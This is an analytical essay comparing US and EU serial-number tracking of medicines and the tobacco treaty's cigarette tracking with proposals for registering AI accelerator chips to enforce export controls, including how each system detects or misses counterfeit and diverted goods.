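# Tracking medicines and cigarettes by serial number: lessons for AI chip tracking

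## What serialised tracking is and why it is compared with AI chip tracking

Serialised tracking means following goods one unit at a time. A manufacturer puts a different code on every pack, and firms or public authorities keep records tied to each code. A person with a pack can then check whether its code is genuine and, in some systems, which firms have owned the pack. The United States and the European Union require serialised tracking for most prescription medicines, and an international treaty requires it for cigarettes in the countries that have joined.

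The regulators behind these laws share a problem. A factory sells millions of small, valuable objects that are easy to carry off and resell, and it may not know where they are after the first sale. Batch numbers, the older tool, help only a little because every pack from one production run carries the same number. In its *Policy paper on traceability of medical products* (2021), a guide for national regulators, the World Health Organization judges that batch numbers may be enough for a recall but cannot reveal a fake that enters the supply chain.

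Some writers on AI policy want unit-by-unit records for AI accelerators, the chips (such as data-centre GPUs) that train and run AI models. US export rules restrict sales of the most advanced accelerators to China and some other countries, but smugglers still get them there. Experience with tracking medicines and cigarettes can help show whether a government could use a list of serial numbers and owners to find out where its exported accelerators went, and what else it would need.

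### One carton, from factory to pharmacy

Suppose a factory sells a carton of ten bottles of a prescription medicine to a wholesaler, which sells it to a pharmacy.

The first step is serialisation, in which the factory gives each bottle its own code. This unit-level identifier combines a product code, shared by every bottle of that medicine and size, with a serial number that no other such bottle has. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Enhanced Drug Distribution Security at the Package Level* (2023) allows serial numbers of up to 20 characters. The barcode on an American bottle also holds the lot number and expiry date. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) requires European manufacturers to randomise their serial numbers so that a forger has almost no chance of guessing a valid one. If the numbers ran in sequence, a forger could use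 the number on one genuine bottle to work out others.

Next the packers put the ten bottles into the carton, give the carton its own code and store a list of the ten bottle codes under it. This is called aggregation, and the same step links cartons to a pallet. The wholesaler can now scan the carton once, look up the list and record all ten bottles as received without opening it. Regulators call this inference, because nobody has looked at the bottles. FDA therefore advises firms to rely on it only while the manufacturer's seal is intact, and to treat the goods as suspect if the seal is broken when they arrive.

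The list can also be wrong from the start. In one of FDA's examples, the record lists ten bottles but only nine arrive. This may be a clerical error, so FDA asks the buyer to hold the goods and resolve the discrepancy within ten business days. Two bottles with the same serial number are more serious, and firms should treat them as suspect immediately.

When the factory sells the carton, it sends the wholesaler an electronic transaction record listing what was sold, the date, the buyer and seller, and all ten bottle codes. The wholesaler sends a similar record to the pharmacy. A "transaction" in the US statute requires a change of ownership, as Shope points out in *Towards Global Harmonization*, a comparison of American, European and Taiwanese law. A company that moves the carton from its own warehouse to its own pharmacy therefore need not create a record. The records show who owned a bottle,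 which usually, but not always, indicates where it was.

These records let an official track a bottle forward as it moves and trace it back through its past holders. If a patient falls ill, the investigator asks the pharmacy who sold it the bottle, then asks the wholesaler the same question, and so on back to the factory. How quickly this can be done depends partly on where the records are kept. Some countries keep them in one government database. FDA prefers designs in which each firm controls its own data, which means the investigator has to get the records from each firm in turn.

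Verification is a simpler check that needs no history. The pharmacist scans the bottle, and a database shows whether the manufacturer issued that code and whether it is still valid. In the EU, the pharmacist or other dispenser (a body that supplies medicines to patients) then marks the code as used, which is called decommissioning. Scanning a second bottle with the same code will then raise an alert.

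This check tests the code but not the medicine itself, so WHO wants tamper-evident packaging as well. If a bottle with a copied code reaches a pharmacy scanner before the genuine bottle does, the copy passes and the genuine bottle triggers an alert. WHO also warns that badly configured scanners are likely to produce false alerts about lawful stock.

### Counterfeits coming in, genuine goods going out

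A counterfeit is a unit that is not what its label says. EU medicines law calls such a unit "falsified", and the European Medicines Agency's *Falsified medicines* page keeps "counterfeit" for breaches of trademark and other intellectual property. Diversion is the movement of a genuine unit to a buyer or place that the rules do not allow. Counterfeiting and diversion need different tools, but people can easily assume that a system that works well against one also stops the other.

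Verification is a strong defence against fake medicines if they go to dispensers who scan. It rejects codes that a forger has made up. If the forger copies one real code onto a thousand labels, at most one bottle should get through, as long as the system decommissions codes promptly. But a bottle sold from a market stall is never scanned. The European rules aim only to keep falsified medicines out of the "legal supply chain".

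Now suppose the wholesaler sells the real carton to a smuggler. All ten codes are genuine, valid and unused, so a check on the codes finds nothing wrong. An official who finds the bottles somewhere else can detect the diversion if there is a record of who last held the carton and where it was supposed to go.

Much of the tobacco treaty follows this second logic. The WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (2012) is an offshoot of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), the main international tobacco treaty. It lists the data that a government must be able to reach from the code on a pack:

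- the date and place of manufacture, down to the machine and the shift
- the first independent customer, with invoice and payment records
- the intended market and shipping route
- any known later buyer

One stated purpose of tracking is to find "the point of diversion". Tobacco Tactics' *Track and Trace*, an explainer on a website about the tobacco industry, says that authorities follow a pack until someone has paid all the taxes on it. If the pack turns up on the illicit market, they trace it back to where it was diverted.

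This kind of tracing can begin only after someone finds a pack. The records then show the last reported holder. That holder is the culprit if the culprit stopped reporting, or a shell company if the culprit invented a buyer.

Medicines law is mainly about fakes and the tobacco treaty is largely about diversion, though each covers both. The US statute, as Shope quotes it, counts diverted and stolen medicines as suspect along with counterfeits, and the tobacco treaty also outlaws packs with false stamps. Export rules for AI chips, like the tobacco treaty, are about diversion, since a smuggled accelerator is worth having only if it is real. Tobacco is therefore the closer match on this point, and a chip regulator would learn rather little from a high catch rate for fakes at European pharmacy counters.

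### Why AI chips raise the question

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips since 2022. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), a further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, writes that the aim is to stop China from reaching American technology through data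 centres abroad. Knowing the first buyer is not enough to enforce such rules, because chips pass through server builders, distributors and resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that following every chip's full paper trail is not feasible, and proposes tracing a random sample. Other proposals would create a chip register, a database of individual accelerators, their holders and their transfers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would begin with unique IDs and a registry, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits. A register relies on holders to report each transfer, and smugglers have an incentive not to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes a register, but acknowledges that without routine checks it could become "symbolic rather than operational".

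These proposals for tracking AI chips mostly take their precedents from fields other than medicines and cigarettes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* borrows from certification schemes for sustainable commodities, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* borrows from the tracking of satellite ownership. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that sellers apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. It also proposes that someone verify that old chips have been retired, much as happens with chemical or nuclear materials, so that nobody quietly resells them.

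Medicines and cigarettes get less attention, although they are the goods for which governments have tried to put a code on every unit across a whole industry. Nobody seems to have worked out the comparison in detail, so any lesson for chips is an inference. One difference is that a chip might be able to signal its location, unlike a bottle of medicine. Tavenner describes growing interest among US policymakers in location verification, which means checking where a chip is by signals from the chip or by inspection.

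### Three regimes and the evidence on them

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires an identifier on each pack and a transaction record at each change of ownership. Its electronic pack-by-pack rules were due to apply from 27 November 2023. WHO classes the Act's system as full track and trace because some form of documentation or verification accompanies every sale.

The EU's Falsified Medicines Directive dates from 2011, and since 9 February 2019 most prescription medicines have had to carry a unique identifier and an anti-tampering device. Manufacturers load the identifiers into linked databases, and dispensers check them at the end of the supply chain. Wholesalers check only the packs at higher risk of falsification.

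The *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* came into force on 25 September 2018, according to the UN Treaty Collection. It gives each party five years from joining to put unique markings on cigarette packs. Each party controls its own system, may not delegate its duties to the tobacco industry, and must answer other parties' queries through a shared information point.

WHO promises only modest benefits from such systems. Its *Country experiences on implementation of traceability for medical products* (2025) says that traceability may not keep out every falsified product but can reduce the risk and lead to earlier detection. WHO noted in 2021 that there was little peer-reviewed evidence on how these systems had worked in practice, and it drew on surveys and interviews with the officials implementing them, who are not neutral.

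Much of the available evidence consists of adoption records, which show who has passed a law or met a deadline. Governments and firms usually supply these records themselves. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025) drew on reports from 46 of the 69 parties due to submit them. Of those 46, 70% said they mark cigarette packs, and 91% of that group said the marking is unique to each pack. About 29 of the 69 parties therefore reported using unique markings, but this does not show that anyone reads them.

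System data and audits show more directly how a system is working. They count scans, errors and alerts, and compare records with the goods on the shelf. They miss whatever never enters the system, so a low number of alerts could mean few fakes or little scanning. Case reports, which follow a particular fake or diverted consignment, are the best source on how people beat a system and how they get caught. They cannot show how often either happens, because the smugglers who succeed do not appear in them.

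Market estimates try to measure how much illicit trade remains, which is the result regulators care about. This is difficult because people hide illicit trade, and changes are hard to attribute to a tracking system because taxes, prices and policing can also change while it is being introduced. Estimates can also include products that tracking would not detect. WHO cites an estimate that one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries is substandard or falsified, but "substandard" covers authorised products that fail their quality standards, and these would carry valid codes.

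## How the US and EU medicine systems work

The US system records each sale of a pack, so investigators can trace its chain of owners, but it does not raise an alert when two packs carry the same code. The EU system mainly checks packs at the start and end of the supply chain. It alerts the pharmacist at the counter to a duplicate code, but its database does not show who sold the pack to whom.

### From pedigrees to a national law

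Congress first tried to make wholesalers document the origin of their drugs in 1987, with the Prescription Drug Marketing Act. The act required a wholesaler to give its buyer a "pedigree", a statement of every earlier sale of the drug. It exempted "authorized distributors of record", the wholesalers with a continuing relationship with the manufacturer. This exemption caused most of the law's problems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Security*, an October 2013 briefing for Congress. Smaller wholesalers bought most of their stock from the exempt firms, which did not have to pass on any records, so the smaller wholesalers lacked the sales history they were required to provide.

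FDA issued detailed rules in 1999. The federal Small Business Administration objected that enforcing them would put at least 4,000 of these smaller wholesalers out of business. FDA postponed the rules several times, and in late 2006 a court blocked key parts of them. After that, FDA asked only for pedigrees that went back to the last authorised distributor, so the record usually didn't go back to the factory.

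States wrote their own laws in the meantime, and by 2013 about half of them had one. Pharma Manufacturing's *The State of E-Pedigree Laws* (2005) rated Florida's the strictest because it would require pedigrees for all drugs from July 2006. But ComputerTalk's *Viewpoints* (2014), a comment in a pharmacy technology magazine, describes Florida's system as a paper one with no serial numbers and no duties for manufacturers. A pharmacy could return a medicine within seven days without updating its pedigree. Without serial numbers, nothing tied a pedigree to particular bottles, so a dishonest wholesaler could have used genuine paperwork to sell other bottles of the same drug.

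California passed a more ambitious law in 2004. It would have required a serial number on each pack and an electronic pedigree that every owner, from the manufacturer to the pharmacy, had to add to. Slides by Herold of the state's pharmacy board list fines of $5,000 per transaction. The state postponed the start more than once, and the law never took effect. A clause in the law cancelled its pedigree rules as soon as Congress legislated on the subject. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a less extensive federal law could therefore cancel a stronger state one.

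Congress nearly passed a medicine-tracing law in 2012. According to RAPS's *Senate Track and Trace Legislative Draft Includes Lot-Level Requirements and New Penalties* (2013), a report by a society for regulatory professionals, legislators dropped the plan because they could not agree on who would pay, what the system would look like, or whether it should track batches or single packs. The 2013 draft avoided the last dispute by requiring firms to trace batches first and single packs ten years later.

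The Drug Supply Chain Security Act kept that timetable when it became law on 27 November 2013. It also bars states from imposing stricter tracing rules. California's rules lapsed the same day, according to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Changes in Pharmacy Law for 2014* (2014). Some of the state's pharmacists had already run pilot projects to prepare for those rules.

### What the American seller hands over

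The Act requires a product identifier made up of the National Drug Code, a serial number, the lot number and the expiry date. Manufacturers must print it on each package in a form that both people and scanners can read, and sealed cases also carry an identifier. The U.S. Code's *Pharmaceutical Distribution Supply Chain* (2014) defines a "package" as the smallest unit that the manufacturer intends to sell to a dispenser. If a pharmacist fills a patient's vial with thirty tablets from a bottle of five hundred, only the bottle has an identifier.

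Two documents go with each sale. The first, transaction information, is the list of goods, pack codes, date, buyer and seller described earlier. In the second, the transaction statement, the seller states that it is authorised, that it bought the goods from an authorised firm, and that it received the required documents from the previous owner. It also states that it has not knowingly shipped suspect goods or falsified the records.

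Until 2023, sellers also had to provide a third document, the transaction history, which listed the earlier sales back to the manufacturer. It had a gap similar to the one in the 1987 law. When a wholesaler bought from another wholesaler that had bought directly from the manufacturer, the history it passed on could start with that earlier wholesaler instead of the manufacturer. The requirement to provide a history ended on 27 November 2023, as FDA's 2024 notice of exemptions confirms. The law has required pack-by-pack records since the same date, although FDA has given firms extra time to comply.

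After the change, a pharmacy can no longer trace a pack's earlier sales from the documents that come with it, an ability California had wanted to keep. The pharmacy sees only its own supplier's name and that supplier's statement about the firm it bought from. An investigator can still recover the earlier sales, because each firm's records now list individual packs and one firm's purchase should match another's sale.

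To make those assurances more reliable, the Act allows firms to deal only with "authorized" trading partners. Manufacturers must be registered with FDA, and wholesalers and pharmacies must have a licence. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* directs FDA to set national licensing standards for wholesalers that include fingerprinting of managers, inspections of premises and, in most cases, a surety bond of $100,000. Licensing keeps out sellers with no legal business, but does little to stop a licensed firm that decides to cheat.

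Like transfers within one company, dispensing to a patient and transfers between hospitals under common control do not count as transactions, so they leave no record of sale. A logistics company may store a pack for months without appearing in the chain of owners, because it never buys the pack. Doctors who administer drugs in their own practices are exempt from the tracing and verification duties. This exemption is significant because some American practices bought counterfeit Avastin, a cancer drug, from foreign distributors before the Act.

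### Suspect packs

A firm that has reason to think a pack is counterfeit, stolen, diverted or otherwise unfit must keep it apart from saleable stock and investigate with its trading partners. The firm checks its transaction records and verifies the codes on the packs. Manufacturers and wholesalers must verify the code on each suspect pack, but a pharmacy has to verify only three suspect packs or 10% of them, whichever is more.

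That sample can easily miss a few bad packs in a large delivery. If five of a pharmacy's 200 suspect packs have invented codes, a pharmacist who picks twenty packs at random has about a 59% chance of missing all five. The sampling rule works much better when most of the delivery is fake.

If the firm finds credible evidence against the goods, the Act classes them as "illegitimate product". Within 24 hours, the firm must notify FDA and any immediate trading partner that may have received them. It must also remove the goods from the supply chain and keep a sample for testing. Firms that receive the warning must search their own stock, and each firm must keep its records of the case for six years. All these duties apply only after someone suspects a problem, and the Act does not require pharmacists to scan each pack before handing it over.

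### Records that stay with the firms

The US has no national database of medicine sales. Buyers and sellers keep their own transaction records for at least six years, and officials may ask for them only during a recall or an investigation of suspect or illegitimate goods. Wholesalers must otherwise keep the information confidential. US law also requires firms to have systems for gathering the records of a medicine's sales all the way back to the manufacturer. An authorised trading partner can also have these records gathered when it is investigating a suspect pack.

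Manufacturers and wholesalers normally have 24 hours to answer an official, and pharmacies have two business days. If a pack went from the factory through two wholesalers to a pharmacy, an official who starts at the pharmacy and questions one firm at a time could wait up to five days for the full chain, or longer over a weekend. Questioning the manufacturer and the pharmacy at the same time would be faster, since the manufacturer knows its first buyer.

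This works only if the firms' computers can read one another's records. FDA recommends a standard called Electronic Product Code Information Services (EPCIS), from GS1, the organisation behind most retail barcodes. An EPCIS file is a list of events, such as a factory assigning codes, packing bottles into a carton, or shipping the carton to a buyer. For each event, it records what happened, when and where it happened, and which units were involved. ECA's *FDA's Guidance on Track & Trace Standards*, an item in a newsletter on drug manufacturing, reports that FDA found considerable agreement in the industry that EPCIS was suitable.

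EPCIS gives firms a common format for their files but does not gather those files in one place. The Act also bars FDA from requiring particular business systems. Small pharmacies may have no direct connection for exchanging EPCIS files, and *FDA finalizes guidance on standards for tracing products through supply chain* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports that FDA lets trading partners use web portals and email instead. A common format also cannot show that an entry is true, so a buyer's software will read a shipment that a wholesaler invented as easily as a real one.

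A chip register built like this would suit an official who has a smuggled chip and wants to trace its past owners. It would be much less useful for finding out where all the exported chips are today, because no one would have complete records.

### Asking the manufacturer about a code

An American firm that doubts a code sends a verification request to the manufacturer, or to the repackager if another company repacked the drug under a new code. The firm can tell which company to ask from the product code on the label, which identifies the medicine. That company normally has 24 hours to reply. It can run its own secure database or use one operated by somebody else, but it must still answer requests that arrive by other means. Repackagers have to keep records that connect their new codes to the original ones, so repacked drugs should remain traceable.

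Wholesalers routinely make such checks only when a customer returns a medicine. Before reselling it, the wholesaler must verify the code on each pack, or on the case if it is still sealed, and must be able to match the return with the records of the original sale. Returns deserve this attention because the wholesaler expects the goods and recognises the product, which makes it easier to slip in a fake.

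The U.S. Code defines verification as determining whether the identifier on a pack corresponds to one that the manufacturer assigned. When a manufacturer replies to a verification request, it must also say if it has reason to believe the product is illegitimate. It does not have to know whether a pharmacy has already sold a pack with the same code, and usually it has no way to know.

### The European databases

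European legislators began with rules for the medicine pack rather than for its sale. The Falsified Medicines Directive (2011/62/EU) required two safety features, a unique identifier and an anti-tampering device, but left much of the design open. It told the European Commission to study the costs and benefits of different codes, different rules on who should check them and when, and different ways to run the databases. Delegated Regulation 2016/161 then settled these questions.

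The European identifier has the same four elements as the American one, plus a national reimbursement number in countries that require it. The chance of guessing a valid serial number must be below one in ten thousand. The combination of product code and serial number must stay unique until at least a year after the pack expires or five years after its release, whichever is later.

Manufacturers and the companies that hold the marketing authorisations set up the databases through non-profit bodies, and manufacturers pay for them. Wholesalers and pharmacies may join these bodies for free, and national regulators can take up to a third of the seats on their boards. The industry therefore runs the system under public supervision, whereas the tobacco treaty forbids governments from handing their tracking duties to the tobacco industry.

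The European Commission built the system around a central router, called the hub, and a set of national databases. Some countries may share a database. Before a pack leaves the factory for sale, the authorisation holder must make sure that its code is in the database of every country where it is meant to be sold. The upload also names the product, the manufacturer, the intended countries and the wholesalers that distribute on the authorisation holder's behalf. The hub keeps a copy of some of this information, including which countries each batch was made for, but the serial numbers of individual packs are stored in the national databases and not in the hub.

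The hub links the national databases when a pack crosses a border. Suppose a pharmacist in Austria scans a pack made for Germany. The Austrian database doesn't have the pack's code, so it passes the query to the hub. The hub uses the product and batch details to identify the pack as German, sends the query to the German database and returns the reply. A database must answer at least 95% of queries within 300 milliseconds, not counting the internet connection, because a pharmacist has a customer waiting.

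Some traders buy medicines in one EU country and repackage them for another. If they replace the old code, they must check and decommission it, then upload a new one. The hub links the old batch and its codes to the new batch and its codes, but it does not have to record which new pack came from which old one. A trace through a repackager may therefore identify only a batch, not an individual pack.

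### Who scans in Europe, and when

A European wholesaler must scan medicines that customers have returned. It must also scan medicines it buys from another wholesaler, unless the seller holds the marketing authorisation or has a written contract to distribute for the holder. The databases list these contract distributors, so a buyer can look up whether it has to scan. Wholesalers do not have to scan medicines that come straight from the factory, change owner without leaving the warehouse, or move between two warehouses of the same company in the same country.

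The rules focus checks on the points where goods from unfamiliar suppliers could enter the supply chain. They don't require scans for much of a medicine's normal journey. When a wholesaler scans a pack to check its code, the code stays active so that others can check it later.

At the pharmacy, the pharmacist checks both safety features and decommissions the code when supplying the patient. Hospitals may do this at any time while they hold the pack, so nurses don't have to scan it at the bedside. A pharmacist who supplies only part of a pack decommissions the code when first opening it. During a technical failure, the pharmacist can write down the code, supply the medicine and check the code once the connection returns, so a fake can reach a patient during an outage.

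Wholesalers also decommission some packs, including those due to be destroyed or shipped out of the EU. Member States may ask them to decommission packs for customers such as dentists, prisons and nursing homes, which may have no scanners. A firm can reverse a mistaken decommissioning, but only at the same premises, within ten days and before the pack reaches the public.

The export rule makes sense for a system that protects European patients, but it would be wrong for chips because it closes the record at the border, and an export regulator needs to track chips from that point on.

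The tamper-evident seal is needed because the code on a genuine, unsold box stays valid even if someone opens the box and swaps the contents. A broken seal may then be the only visible sign. For this reason, when a wholesaler has decommissioned a pack early for a customer such as a dentist, the customer must still check the seal when supplying the patient. An intact seal does little to show that the box itself is genuine, because a forger who makes a box from scratch can seal it too.

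When a code fails, the pharmacist sees an alert, and the database flags a possible falsification unless it lists the product as recalled, withdrawn or awaiting destruction. The pharmacist must not supply the pack and must inform the authorities immediately. The body that runs the database must investigate, and it notifies regulators if it confirms a fake. Many alerts have other causes, such as data errors.

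Each database also keeps an audit trail of every operation on a code and the user who performed it. Regulators can get this trail immediately on request. The firms own the data they generate, and the body running the database needs their agreement to look at the trail unless it is investigating a flagged incident. The trail contains only operations performed in the database, which do not include ordinary sales, so it is not a tracking record.

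### One pack through both systems

A pack might go from the factory to a national wholesaler, then to a regional wholesaler, then to a pharmacy and a patient. In this example, the national wholesaler buys directly from the manufacturer but has no contract to distribute on its behalf.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The factory releases the pack | The manufacturer keeps the code in its own records | The code goes into the database of the intended country |
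| The national wholesaler buys it | Buyer and seller each keep a record that lists the pack | No scan required |
| The regional wholesaler buys it | Buyer and seller each keep a record that lists the pack | The regional wholesaler scans the code, which stays active |
| The pharmacy buys it | Buyer and seller each keep a record that lists the pack | No scan required |
| The patient receives it | No scan or transaction record required | The pharmacist checks the seal and the code, then decommissions the code |

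An American official could later collect evidence from four firms that three sales took place. A European official would find three entries in one database: the upload, the regional wholesaler's scan and the pharmacist's scan. The national wholesaler appears in none of them. If the national wholesaler did have a distribution contract, the regional wholesaler would not need to scan either, and the database would hold only the upload and the pharmacist's scan.

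If the regional wholesaler instead sells the pack to a smuggler and reports nothing, neither system raises an alarm. The American records still list the regional wholesaler as the last owner. In Europe, the code stays active. The wholesaler's scan may offer a clue, but only because this wholesaler had to scan the pack, which some wholesalers don't. If a manufacturer learns that particular packs have been stolen, it must decommission their codes, so a scan will fail if the packs return to legal trade.

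### A copy with the same code

A forger could photograph the label on the genuine pack and print the same product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date on a box of fake medicine, so that two packs carry the same code. A corrupt wholesaler with a valid licence could then sell the fake to an honest wholesaler in another part of the country, which would sell it to a pharmacy there.

In the United States, the honest wholesaler confirms that the seller is licensed. The transaction information lists the copied code, which matches the one on the box. The transaction statement is false, but the wholesaler cannot tell that from reading it. Under the old rules, the seller would also have had to forge at least part of a transaction history. Now it only has to state that it bought the medicine from an authorised firm.

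If the honest wholesaler has doubts about the pack, it can send the code to the manufacturer. The manufacturer did assign that code, so it replies that the code matches. It might become suspicious if it noticed that two unconnected firms had asked about the same pack, or if it compared the request with its own sales records, but the basic check requires neither. The fake then goes to the pharmacy and can reach a patient without anyone checking the code again.

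If the genuine pack and the copy happen to pass through the same company, its records will contain one serial number twice, which FDA treats as grounds for immediate suspicion. Otherwise, somebody will discover the copy only after suspecting the medicine for another reason, such as a patient falling ill or the tablets being the wrong colour.

From that point, the investigator can use the American records to trace the fake from the pharmacy to the honest wholesaler and then to the corrupt one, which has to show where it bought the pack. If it names the national wholesaler, that firm's records show that it sold the pack with that code to someone else. If it names a company that does not exist, the trail ends with the corrupt wholesaler. Either way, the investigator learns which firm to question, though possibly long after the patient has taken the fake.

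In Europe, whether the fake is caught depends on when a pharmacy supplies the genuine pack with the same code. The honest wholesaler has to scan the fake because it bought it from a wholesaler with no distribution contract. If a pharmacy has already supplied the genuine pack, the code is no longer active, and the scan triggers an alert before the fake reaches a patient. If the genuine pack is still in a warehouse, the fake passes. The next required check is at the pharmacy counter, where the fake will fail if the genuine pack has been sold by then.

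If a pharmacy sells the fake first, its scan marks the code as used and the patient takes the fake home. The alert comes when another pharmacist tries to supply the genuine pack, perhaps months later, and must then refuse to hand it over. The audit trail shows which pharmacy used the code earlier, so investigators can go there and try to reach the patient.

The clash may be discovered even if nobody buys the genuine pack, because firms must also scan packs before destroying or exporting them. It can stay hidden permanently if the genuine pack is lost, or stolen without the theft being reported, before anyone scans it. A forger who could arrange this would have a copy that passes every code check.

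If a hospital scans a genuine pack on delivery and decommissions it then, any copy scanned elsewhere after that will fail. But a fake that someone slips into the hospital's own stock after the delivery scan may never be checked, because the rules let the hospital inspect the seal on delivery too.

Even when the European system raises an alert promptly, its database identifies only the two pharmacies and the honest wholesaler that scanned the fake. It does not identify the corrupt wholesaler, which had no reason to scan its own fake. To find that firm, investigators have to ask the honest wholesaler for its invoices.

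## How the tobacco tracking systems work

Legislators wrote the medicine laws mainly to keep fakes out, but governments began tracking cigarettes because genuine packs from the biggest tobacco companies kept turning up untaxed in places where nobody had officially sent them.

### Exports that never arrived

Excise duty on cigarettes normally goes to the country where they will be smoked, so a factory can export them without paying the duty at home. Smugglers made large profits from this rule in the 1990s. A manufacturer would sell a container of its own brand for export, and customs arrangements would suspend the tax while the container was in transit. Somewhere along the route the cigarettes disappeared from the paperwork, and street sellers then sold them tax-free, sometimes in the country that had exported them.

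According to *Global health 2050*, a study of how to reduce premature deaths, international tobacco companies organised smuggling from the United States into Canada in the mid-1990s. Canada briefly cut its tobacco taxes as a result, and smokers bought an extra 30 to 40 billion cigarettes. The study argues that large-scale smuggling happens only with the industry's active help, and that companies help because smuggling protects their market share and scares finance ministries out of raising taxes. That may fit the 1990s better than the present, since *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, describes illegal cigarette factories in almost all member states.

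### What the treaty requires

The Conference of the Parties to the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control adopted the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products in 2012. The protocol's tracking rules, in Article 8, require a unique, secure and non-removable marking on every packet and on any outer packaging. Countries have five years to meet this requirement for cigarettes and rolling tobacco, and ten years for other tobacco products. They may require the tobacco industry to pay the costs.

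The marking itself must contain the date and place of manufacture, the factory, a description of the product and, if the manufacturer knows it, the country of intended sale. The other required data can be stored in a database that officials access using the code.

The treaty requires a detailed record up to the first independent customer, but later buyers have to be recorded only if they are "known". Countries do not have to track a pack once all its taxes have been paid.

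The treaty sets up a global information-sharing focal point at the secretariat of the tobacco convention to deal with packs that cross borders. If customs officers seize cigarettes made in another country, they can use the focal point to ask that country for its data, which stay in the national systems. An interim version has been running since September 2023, according to WHO FCTC's *Global information-sharing focal point* (2024), a decision by the treaty's members. The members also asked the secretariat to build a library of each country's code patterns, so that requests go to the right place. A country may request data only to detect or investigate illicit trade. The other country must not withhold information unreasonably, but it answers "in accordance with its national law", which leaves room for refusals.

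An officer must read the code before sending a query, which is not always possible. *Status of the tobacco product tracking and tracing system* (Joossens, 2023), a review for the campaign group Smoke Free Partnership, notes that some countries hide the code inside a tax stamp or encrypt it, so only their own officials can read it. The EU prints its codes openly, but they contain details in shorthand. In 2023 the EU told the bodies that issue its codes to publish instructions for decoding them.

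Tax stamps are the main alternative to the European design. A country puts a stamp on each pack to show that the tax has been paid, and some stamps now carry a unique code. Joossens notes that these schemes generally leave out cartons, pallets and exports. But because Kenya does not stamp cigarettes for export, inspectors there can easily spot a pack that was declared as an export and then diverted to the local market. Inspectors who find the same pack abroad have no stamp to check.

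### Licences, customers and machines

The treaty requires licensing as well as codes. Anyone who makes, imports or exports tobacco products or cigarette-making machines must have a licence or be covered by a similar control system. Applicants must give their production capacity, bank accounts, intended market and the serial numbers of their machines. Countries should also try to license wholesalers, transporters, retailers and commercial growers.

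Firms must check who their customers are and watch whether those customers order more than their market could plausibly smoke. This check would have been useful in the 1990s, since a small country that imports far more cigarettes than its people smoke is probably passing some on. Countries also require, "where appropriate", that payment match the invoice and come through a bank in the intended market. A smuggler who invented a foreign buyer would then also need a bank account in that buyer's country.

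Controls on manufacturing inputs are less developed. The treaty covers machines, but for other inputs it called only for research into whether any are essential, identifiable and controllable. The members were still dealing with that research in November 2025, when they adopted WHO FCTC's *Evidence-based research* (2025). EU law has no common rules on raw tobacco, machinery, filters or cigarette paper, and customs officials told the European Court of Auditors that illegal factories can exploit this gap.

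### A pack in the EU system

The EU adopted its tracking law, Article 15 of the Tobacco Products Directive (2014/40/EU), in 2014. The detailed rules are in Regulation 2018/574 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). The system started on 20 May 2019 for cigarettes and rolling tobacco, and on 20 May 2024 for all other tobacco products. It covers all tobacco products made in the EU, including exports, as well as imports meant for sale there.

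**Registration.** Before any pack moves, each firm in the chain obtains a code for itself and one for each of its sites, including factories, shops and even vending machines. Manufacturers also register their cigarette-making machines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/448* (2023) extended this to separate machine parts, because factories swap modules between machines. If a government cancels a firm's code, the codes for its sites and machines lapse too.

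**Pack codes.** Each member state appoints a code issuer, and manufacturers must order their pack codes from it, stating the product, machine, intended market and shipping route. The issuer generates the codes within two working days and sends them to the tracking database before sending them to the factory. The factory adds the date and hour of production. Unused codes expire after six months.

Tobacco factories cannot generate codes freely, which limits unrecorded production. Otherwise, a dishonest factory could print a second set of codes for cigarettes it never declared.

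**Line scanning.** A dishonest factory could also produce packs with no code. Manufacturers therefore have to scan every pack just after marking it, to confirm that the code is there and readable. An independent company installs a device that records this check, as a video or a log file that the manufacturer cannot alter. Since the 2023 changes, the device must also record any pack that did not receive a code. Manufacturers keep the recordings for nine months and show them to governments on request, so an omission may go unnoticed if no official asks. Production entirely by hand is exempt.

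Firms may use aggregation to track cartons, cases and pallets instead of single packs, and may generate the codes for these containers themselves. The treaty does not require aggregation, but Joossens argues that in practice no one could track cigarettes without it.

**Movements and payments.** A firm must report a dispatch, or a transfer between vehicles on the way, during the 24 hours before it happens, so officials can learn of a shipment in time to stop the lorry. The receiving firm has 24 hours after the goods arrive to report the arrival, though from May 2028 larger firms will have three. Sellers also report orders, invoices and payments. The tobacco records therefore show where a pack went and who bought it, while the American medicine records show only changes of ownership.

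**Databases.** Each manufacturer or importer hires an outside company to run a database, called a primary repository, for its own products. Wholesalers send their reports through a central router, which passes them to the right primary repository. A single secondary repository also receives an immediate copy of every report. Officials can use it to search the whole industry's records and set automatic alerts for duplicate codes, stolen goods or sudden changes in trade. In December 2018 the Commission chose Dentsu Aegis Network to run the secondary repository, according to EUbusiness' *Tobacco traceability and security features* (2019), a reprint of the Commission's questions and answers.

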